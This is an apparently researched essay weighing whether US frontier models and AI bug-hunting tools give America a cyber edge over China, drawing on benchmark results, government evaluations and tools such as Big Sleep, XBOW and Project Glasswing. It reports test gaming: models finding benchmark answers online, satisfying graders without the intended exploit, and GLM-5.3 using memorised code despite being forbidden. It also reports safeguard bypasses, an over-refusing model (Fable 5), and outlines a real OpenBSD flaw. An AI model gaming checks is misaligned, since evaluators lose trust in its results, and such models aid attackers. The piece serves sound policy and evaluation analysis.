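# Do US frontier models and AI bug-hunting tools give America a cyber edge?

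## The claim and the steps it depends on

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, can search software for security flaws and write the code that turns a flaw into an attack. American companies make the strongest of them. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It withheld the model from general sale and let selected organisations use it to repair their own software and the open-source software that others build on. All twelve launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and Anthropic's terms exclude companies under Chinese or Russian control, as Mosk records in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Officials, executives and analysts in the United States and China have since disputed whether such models give the United States an advantage over China in breaking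 into networks, protecting them, or both.

### How a flaw becomes an intrusion

Every large program contains mistakes. Most do little harm, but one that an attacker could use is called a vulnerability. Mythos Preview found a very obscure, 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. When OpenBSD sends data over the internet, the receiving computer reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code checked the end of each reported stretch but not its beginning. An attacker could therefore report a beginning about two billion places away from any real value, far enough to make the arithmetic overflow. OpenBSD would then treat that number as both below the gap and above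 all the data received so far. It would delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

Anthropic's researchers ran the model inside a scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts. They put the software and its source code in a sealed container, told the model in a paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code, guess at weak places and run the program to test each guess. Another copy of the model then checked whether the reported bug was real and worth attention. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. An AI bug-hunting tool is a system like this one, which uses one or more models to search software for vulnerabilities and check what they find.

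To use a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is working code that makes the vulnerable software do what the attacker wants. Writing one takes a different skill from finding the flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the exercise with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were more worried by this ability to assemble complete attacks than by the ability to find flaws.

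A vulnerability is a zero-day while the program's maintainers do not know about it or have had no time to fix it. Once they publish a fix, or patch, security researchers call it an N-day. It remains dangerous on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch, and the patch itself helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the relevant patch, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026).

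An exploit usually gives an attacker access to one machine, which is seldom the one they are after. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, divides an attack into seven stages: scouting the target, getting in, securing a foothold, collecting passwords and other credentials, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines, and reaching the objective. Testers imitate this sequence in a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, warns in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that its ranges have no active defenders and that models are not penalised for setting off alarms. Real networks often have active defenders and consequences for triggering an alarm.

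The 2025 attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server software, show the whole sequence in a real case. A hacking competition in May revealed a critical flaw, according to the Reuters timeline in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Knew of SharePoint Security Flaw But Failed to Effectively Patch It* (2025). Microsoft issued fixes on 8 July. The Record reported that attacks had started the day before, and the attackers soon found a way round the fixes, so Microsoft had to issue another. SecurityWeek dated the attempts that led to the first public reports to 18 July, eleven days after the attacks began. Around 100 organisations were attacked in a single weekend, and Microsoft named three China-based groups among those responsible. The intruders mostly stole cryptographic keys, which let them return even after the victim had installed the patch, as Charles Carmakal of the security firm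 Mandiant explained in Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patches SharePoint Flaws as Hackers Rush to Exploit Them* (2025). Organisations that patched late therefore also had to remove the intruders.

### Why the same discovery serves both sides

Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided, not from special training by Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues observe that the same gains make the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. American and Chinese organisations also run many of the same operating systems, browsers and servers, so a flaw that one country finds in an adversary's network may also exist in its own. In *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov to expect "a real equity conversation". She meant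 that a government that exploits a flaw abroad must also be able to defend its own infrastructure against it.

The US government has long had a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret for intelligence work. The National Security Agency (NSA) calls a flaw NOBUS ("nobody but us") if it believes only the United States can exploit it. An American model that could find flaws no Chinese model can find would supply NOBUS flaws, but only for as long as the lead lasted. The same flaw cannot give the United States both a defensive and an offensive advantage. If Microsoft patches a hole in Windows, the patch also protects a Chinese ministry that installs it, and if an American agency keeps the hole secret to use against that ministry, American hospitals remain vulnerable too.

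It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more over time. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compare the new models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Some people feared that fuzzers would help attackers; they did, but they also became a standard part of defence. The researchers expect defenders to gain more in the long run but concede that attackers might in the short run. OODA Loop, a security publication, is more pessimistic and argues that AI speeds up attackers' decisions far more than defenders'.

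### The argument in four steps

Put at its strongest, the argument for an American edge runs as follows:

1. American models are better at cyber tasks than Chinese models.
2. Better models find more real flaws in the software that people use.
3. Americans can use this ability while their rivals cannot.
4. The lead lasts long enough for Americans to patch the flaws, or to attack through them, first.

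The conclusion that the United States has a cyber edge over China needs all four, and no single kind of evidence covers them.

Controlled tests compare American and Chinese models by giving them the same tasks and tools and counting the successes. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and its results put American models ahead. Besides lacking defenders, such tests don't capture differences in the scaffolds and tools that attackers use with a model. Booz Allen argues that judging a model in isolation understates the danger for this reason, and a weaker model in a better scaffold may close some of the gap.

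To judge whether the tools find real flaws, one has to look at what they reported in real software and what maintainers confirmed and fixed. A model may do well on a test because it memorized a published flaw, which is impossible with a zero-day that nobody had found. But reports of new flaws are hard for outsiders to check. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities but could describe very few, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities at that point. Contractors did review 198 reports by hand for the company, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

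Whether use stays exclusive depends on contracts, export rules, safeguards (the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from helping with misuse) and theft. Mosk's study is unusually useful here because Anthropic chose who got the model. Relative to Chinese technology firms, the firms with access more than doubled the vulnerabilities they disclosed, adding about 36 a month each. The share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, compared with a pre-launch share of 1.4%. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, and the larger total of disclosures would by itself produce much of the fall in the share. Mosk also points out that Anthropic did not pick its partners at random, that Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, and that a vendor's fix does not show whether customers installed it. Still, the result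 is good evidence that access to the better model changed what firms found, and that Chinese vendors, with the AI tools open to them, did not keep pace.

The question of time requires measuring both the capability lag and how long a repair takes. The capability lag is the number of months between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival's model that performs equally well. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, puts it at six to eight months in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Anthropic's rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, which fits inside such a lag, but users must then install the patch. Microsoft's automatic service, which is fast for the industry, needs about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet, according to Xiao and colleagues. Medical devices and industrial controls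 can take far longer. Attackers no longer need that long to build an exploit. In a test on 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in just under an hour, while the median fix reached users after 19 days.

### Who makes the claim

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, made the claim most bluntly in September 2025, when he said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He was talking about AI in general. CAISI had compared three models from one Chinese developer with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and found the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. The evaluation and Lutnick's statement both came before Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic said the arrival of capabilities like that model's was another reason why the United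 States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology."

The most striking support for the claim comes from Beijing. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security firm 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body, told a conference there in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos was a "cyber nuclear weapon". According to Shen's *Mutually assured disruption?* (2026), he complained that American organisations could use Mythos to scan Chinese systems while China could not even see it, and he demanded an equivalent that would deter the United States as nuclear powers deter one another. Zhou called the danger "one-way transparency" and said that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others", according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He estimated that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind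 in basic capability.

All of these speakers have a stake in the matter. Lutnick's department ran the evaluation he was praising, Anthropic sells the model, and Zhou was unveiling a rival tool in the same speech. Zhou's alarm is decent evidence that Chinese industry takes the gap seriously, but poor evidence of how large the gap is.

### The case against

An opponent can grant that American models are better and still deny that the lead is worth much to a state. One reason is that the companies sell access to their models. Mythos Preview is a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its developer's service or an approved host, but the number of users has grown quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic gave access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and in October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who qualify. Access rules also don't stop everyone.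 In 2025, by Anthropic's account, hackers used its Claude models to attack around 30 organisations.

Rivals can also copy US models through distillation, in which a developer queries someone else's model up to millions of times and trains its own on the answers. McGuire thinks this recovers only part of the costly training process, and the White House accuses Chinese firms of doing it on a large scale. Rivals can also catch up without copying. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* predicts that the capability will not stay exclusive to the United States, and Anthropic wrote when it enlarged Glasswing that cheap models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner." If one of them is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, its users can remove the safeguards.

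The argument also depends on Americans being able to use these models, and both the government and private defenders have had trouble doing so. Before the Mythos announcement, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the White House had ordered federal agencies to phase out its tools. Anthropic went to court over the dispute, and Nextgov reported that the company was meanwhile briefing senior officials on what Mythos could do. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* that restrictions on advanced models are undermining American cybersecurity. Critics had complained that one new Anthropic model, Fable 5, refused every question about cyber matters. Allies'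 access is precarious too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes it as a growing part of national cyber defence that the supplier's country can revoke.

The best reply is that a short lead can have lasting results. A flaw from 1998 patched this year stays patched after Chinese models catch up, and keys stolen through a zero-day may still work after the zero-day is fixed. But programmers keep writing new flaws, and the next model will find some that the last one missed. I think the two sides mainly disagree about how much lasting advantage a temporary lead produces.

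### Three things that "edge" can mean

People in this debate use the same word for better models, better-defended networks and more effective state operations. Lutnick was talking about models, and few of his opponents disagree with him about them.

A country can have the best bug-finding model in the world and still leave its telephone companies open to hackers. In Stanford FSI's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, former US deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger opens by contrasting American companies' world lead in AI and security products with the Salt Typhoon campaign, in which hackers with suspected Chinese state backing got into major US telecommunications networks, stayed there, and copied conversations. Protecting networks depends as much on money and staff as on models. The Council on Foreign Relations has criticised the Trump administration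 for cutting both at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the civilian agency that helps protect American networks, while talking of hitting back at foreign hackers.

State operations depend on people, organisation and law. *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States in Cyberspace*, by Nikita Shah (CSIS, May 2026), argues that China already outpaces the United States in some offensive capabilities, and cites a Dutch military intelligence judgement that the two are "on an even footing". Chinese law requires companies to report the vulnerabilities they find to the state, and Shah puts the number of trained hackers in the hundreds of thousands. A government with that supply may not need the best model to have plenty of zero-days. Shah also repeats a suggestion that China built its own version of Mythos some years ago, which is less persuasive. A secret state system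 could exist without a commercial firm knowing about it, but the suggestion is hard to reconcile with Zhou's admission, a month later, that Chinese models were still behind.

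## Controlled tests of American and Chinese models

The claim that American models are better at cyber tasks than Chinese ones is the easiest of the four steps to check, because a tester can give both the same problems. In the evaluation that Lutnick praised in September 2025, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models.

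CAISI published scores on two cyber benchmarks for six of these seven models that December, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a model must find a secret string by breaking into or examining software. In CVE-Bench, the model must attack a server through a known vulnerability. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of Cybench, against 40.0% for V3.1. On CVE-Bench, the best American score was Opus 4's 66.7%, against 36.7% for V3.1. The best American model therefore led V3.1 by at least 30 points on each benchmark, but Opus 4 led it by only seven points on Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking reached 50.5% on CVE-Bench and made no progress on Cybench.

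Some of the American models' successes did not come from hacking. In November 2025 CAISI reported that it had searched its old test logs with an AI tool and had people check the results. It found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench puzzle by finding the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. Even if each of GPT-5's instances had earned it a whole puzzle, they would explain only 7.5 points of its lead of more than 33. On CVE-Bench, Opus 4 and several OpenAI models sometimes satisfied the automatic grader without using the intended vulnerability. CAISI does not name GPT-5 among them, and GPT-5 scored 65.6% on that test, so the Americans would probably still lead without these cases.

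In May 2026 CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It had tested V4 on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Only one of them, a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles like those in Cybench, concerned hacking. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 46%. V4 scored an estimated 32%, because CAISI ran it on only some of the puzzles. In mathematics V4 was within a few points of GPT-5.5, so the eight-month figure averages a small gap in mathematics with a large one in hacking.

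### How many results become one score

CAISI's method comes from the study of human exams. Item response theory takes a table of who answered which question correctly, and estimates from it both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

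p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability θ equals the task's difficulty δ has an even chance of success. The formula implies that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities. CAISI then scales capability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

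V4 scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. The gap is much smaller on easy tasks. Where V4 succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time. On a hard task where V4 succeeds 5% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 43% of the time. Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the ratio of the odds is between about 11 and 18.

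These figures reflect performance across five equally weighted domains, not the odds of a successful hack. Cyber tasks account for a fifth of the score. The formula also assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty, so a model that is better at one kind of task is better at all of them. V4 does not fit this assumption well, because it is nearly level in mathematics but far behind on the hacking puzzles.

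### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The next Chinese model CAISI evaluated was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released on 16 June 2026. This time CAISI fitted a separate scale to cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and its overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about four months in cyber and six months overall, whereas in 2025 cyber had been among DeepSeek's weakest areas.

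The four-month estimate may understate how far GLM-5.2 trails American models. The cyber benchmarks were public, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. On a software engineering benchmark that CAISI built and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was itself no longer the best American model by then. GLM-5.2 also trailed newer American models on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, Opus 4.8 earned 38.1%, GPT-5.5 earned 40.7% and Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. A fortnight earlier, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described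 GLM-5.2 as rivalling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic work at roughly half the running cost, but it was well behind both at writing exploits.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out in July and did better than GLM-5.2, but the leading American models had moved further ahead. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the leading American models, which the testers did not name, averaged 76.2%. The gap was widest for the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which means that an attacker can make the target run any code they like. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20.

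The same two institutes tested K3 on The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

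Reliability matters more when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. If runs are independent, an attacker whose model succeeds one time in ten needs 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success, while an attacker whose model succeeds seven times in ten needs two. In a range with no defenders, more computing time can make up for a weaker model. On a network where people are watching, 21 failed break-ins would be hard to miss, so the American lead probably matters more there than results from the range suggest.

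### How the lag has changed

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that same month, puts the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured internally for models released between January and September 2025.

The figure of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from puzzles for technically minded beginners to eight tasks that call for ten or more years' experience. Models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. The second kind of test uses the cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. V4 Pro did worse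 than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not at the American frontier even then.

So Chinese models were further behind at sustaining a long attack than at carrying out its separate parts. UK AISI treats this as the weaker of its two results because it comes from only a few cyber ranges. UK AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. The distinction matters for forecasting because better general training could fix the second problem without any progress in hacking.

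The Chinese models' lower prices also narrow the gap. At the developers' advertised rates, a full-length range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. About seventy V4 Pro runs cost as much as one Opus run, but the extra attempts help only if V4 Pro has a real chance of getting past the step where it stalls.

UK AISI warned that its figure of four to seven months was not a prediction of how soon an open-weight model would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and the first evidence on that question came within weeks.

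### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. It said the model had also found many flaws in real software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks.

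Z.ai reached this level quickly and without a new base model. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, in which developers refine a model already trained on a large body of text. The card calls the cyber capability "emergent", but Axios reported that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to improve that capability. If two months of further training can improve cyber capability this much, a developer's lag in general ability is a poor guide to its lag in cyber.

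Outside testers confirmed most of the jump. On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cited that assessment in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits unaided, as Mythos Preview could. Abdullahi (2026) summarises the result fairly in the headline *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Z.ai thus came close to April's leading model in four to five months.

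Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, repeated the exercise on ExploitBench in October. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, compared with 5.22 for Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks. The article also gives Z.ai's own figure, about 8.70, and CAISI's, about 9.8, which is higher partly because CAISI counted the best of three attempts.

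The three GLM-5.3 results range from 52% to 61%. CAISI had put Mythos Preview at 57.2% in July, and the leading American models averaged 76.2% later that month. The testers did not all count attempts in the same way, so differences of a few points are not meaningful, but differences of 15 points or more probably are. GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, the American model of April, but not with the leading American models of July.

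GLM-5.3 was further behind on long attacks. Irregular, an AI security firm, ran it through 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents, each requiring a chain of dependent steps across a simulated network. It completed three at least once. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

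The research group Epoch AI combines cyber results into its own index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry calculates that GLM-5.3 matches the level the best closed models had reached on that index six to seven months earlier. The estimates in months compare as follows.

| Chinese model | Tester and type of test | American level matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
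| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, exploit building | close to Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | closed frontier at the time | 6 to 7 months |

The lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 in the one series that measured both periods in a similar way. It is much less clear that the lag has kept shrinking since then. GLM-5.3 was a large advance on GLM-5.2, but Epoch's estimate of the lag for GLM-5.3 is no shorter than UK AISI's for GLM-5.2, and the two estimates are based on different tests.

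### Reasons for doubt

In its 2026 cyber comparisons, CAISI ran the American models without their system-level safeguards, the filters that a developer operates around a model. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it means the American scores reflect what Anthropic, OpenAI and the users they trust can get from these models. The general public gets less. In a separate CAISI test, GLM-5.2 never refused to develop exploits. For someone with an ordinary account, the gap may therefore be much smaller than the scores suggest, or may even favour the Chinese model.

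Testers can also underrate a model by setting it up badly, and when the model is Chinese this makes the American lead look bigger than it is. The Japanese institute's first run gave GLM-5.3 just 0.61 points out of 16, less than its predecessor. The logs showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that marks its work. After the institute changed three settings, mostly to do with how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, the score rose almost fourteenfold. The institute also reran GLM-5.2 under the new settings, but used its earlier figure for Opus 4.8. To catch such faults, CAISI checks that it can reproduce a developer's published results, but for GLM-5.2 it did so on science questions and mathematics problems, which would not reveal trouble with tools. UK AISI says its own set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

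Memorisation may inflate a model's bug-finding results. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did this even when the testers forbade it. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change without understanding why it is dangerous. This is a reason to discount high scores on bug-finding benchmarks such as CyberGym, and not only those of Chinese models, since Pogorelec reports that Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models.

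ExploitBench is also limited because it tests V8 alone. A real browser runs V8 inside a sandbox, a barrier meant to contain an attacker who has taken control of V8, so a model with a perfect score would still not have broken into Chrome.

The testers have interests in the results. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems. DeepSeek's own figures show V4 level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's show it eight months behind. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tests, whereas DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from the finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of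 simulated tests but never got past those of Anthropic's own models. However, the Japanese result supports what Anthropic found about exploits, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

A harder problem is that these tests cover only models that developers have released or shared. UK AISI and Epoch measure the lag of open-weight models, and this approximates the Chinese lag only because Chinese companies have published their strongest known models. None of these figures, including the gaps based on release dates, would reflect a system that a Chinese company or ministry kept to itself or an American model still inside the laboratory.

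## What AI bug-hunting tools have found in real software

Most controlled tests use flaws that people have already found or planted, so only the record of AI bug-hunting tools on real software can show whether better models also find more new flaws.

### Big Sleep and SQLite

Google's security group, Project Zero, and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built a tool called Big Sleep. In 2024 they tried it on SQLite, a widely used database engine that its developers and Google had been fuzzing for years. They used variant analysis, which rests on the idea that a mistake fixed in one place often survives in another. According to Project Zero, in the successful run the team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and threw out the trivial ones. It then gave the tool the description and text of a change and asked it to search the current code for related problems that the change had not fixed.

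The change in this run concerned the conditions in a database query. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model inside Big Sleep, guessed that SQLite might still mishandle conditions on virtual tables, whose contents a program computes instead of storing. It adapted and ran the test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension missing from Google's copy of SQLite. The model then searched the code for a virtual table that needed no extension, chose one that generates a series of numbers, and wrote a query that crashed SQLite. Its hypothesis had been vague until then, and the bug was only loosely related to the original change. After the crash, the model correctly identified the cause and wrote a report that was almost ready for the team to send.

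SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero and uses −1 for the row's own identifier. The code for this virtual table subtracted one from the column number and used the result as a position in a short list. A query about the row identifier therefore produced −2, and SQLite wrote to memory before the start of the list. A check in Google's test copy stopped the program at that point. Release versions lack that check, so the stray write would corrupt an address that the program uses a moment later, which an attacker could probably exploit.

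Conventional fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because Google's fuzzing service did not include the number-series table and another fuzzing set-up used an older version of the code without the bug. The team then ran a fuzzer on the right version, with the right keywords, for 150 processor-hours and still did not find the flaw. But that fuzzer works poorly on query languages, in which most random input is invalid, and the team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release, so no user had to install a patch.

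Google's second case came in July 2025 and involved real attackers. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, says that Google's threat intelligence staff and Big Sleep together identified a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew of and were about to use. Google reported it for patching before they could use it. A person doing Big Sleep's part would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand under time pressure. Joyce, who is Google's vice president for threat intelligence, does not name the attackers or explain how Google knew their plans, so outsiders cannot verify the account. If it is right, the intelligence deserves as much credit as the model, because Google knew from it which program to search and that the search was urgent.

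### XBOW and Aardvark

In 2025 a tool made by the security company XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems, often for a reward. The Donut's *The top hacker in America is an AI bot* (2025) explains that the ranking counts the vulnerabilities each hacker has reported and weights them by importance.

According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the tool submitted nearly 1,060 reports. The organisations had resolved 130 of them and accepted another 303 as real, together about 41% of the total. They had marked 208 as duplicates and 209 as "informative", often because a programme's rules excluded that kind of flaw, and had yet to decide on more than 150. XBOW's claim on the same page that the organisations confirmed every submission doesn't fit these figures. Over the last 90 days of the run, the organisations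 rated 54 flaws critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so two-thirds were medium or low.

XBOW's tool searched for flaws without human help, and automatic validators then tried to reproduce each one it reported. If the tool reported that an attacker could run code in a visitor's browser, a validator opened the page in a browser to see whether the code ran. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, told an audience he had given them "good reasons not to trust language models" on whether a vulnerability exists. XBOW's security staff also reviewed every report before submission because HackerOne's policy on automated tools required it.

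A place on the leaderboard is good evidence that a tool finds flaws that organisations care about, in live systems it has not seen before. It is weaker evidence of skill, because the ranking rewards volume, and XBOW's tool could scan thousands of web applications at once and used a scoring system to pick the most promising targets. The ranking does not measure cost, the false alarms that staff and validators removed, or the flaws the tool missed. First place on a US leaderboard also cannot show that an American tool is better than a Chinese one.

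OpenAI's Aardvark, originally powered by GPT-5, checks source code for flaws while programmers are still changing it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the tool first reads the whole project and writes a threat model, a description of what the software has to protect. It then compares each new change with that model, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated copy, and attaches a proposed patch for a person to review. OpenAI reported that Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a set of test projects. Ten of its discoveries in real open-source software had received CVE identifiers, the standard catalogue numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities.

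In March 2026 OpenAI renamed the tool Codex Security and built it into its coding product. By then it had scanned 1.2 million code changes and found 792 critical vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* (2026). That is about one for every 1,500 changes. When critical vulnerabilities are this rare, the number of false alarms matters more than the 92% detection figure. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of the changes would have produced about 12,000 false alarms alongside those 792 findings.

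### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's project is the largest of these efforts. On 22 May 2026, six weeks after the launch, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Anthropic gave examples but no total for how many vulnerabilities the partners had confirmed or patched. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than its team expects from human testers. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

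Anthropic has been more open about its own scan of open-source projects. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) shared the May figures for reports and patches with a security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the dashboard.

| Open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
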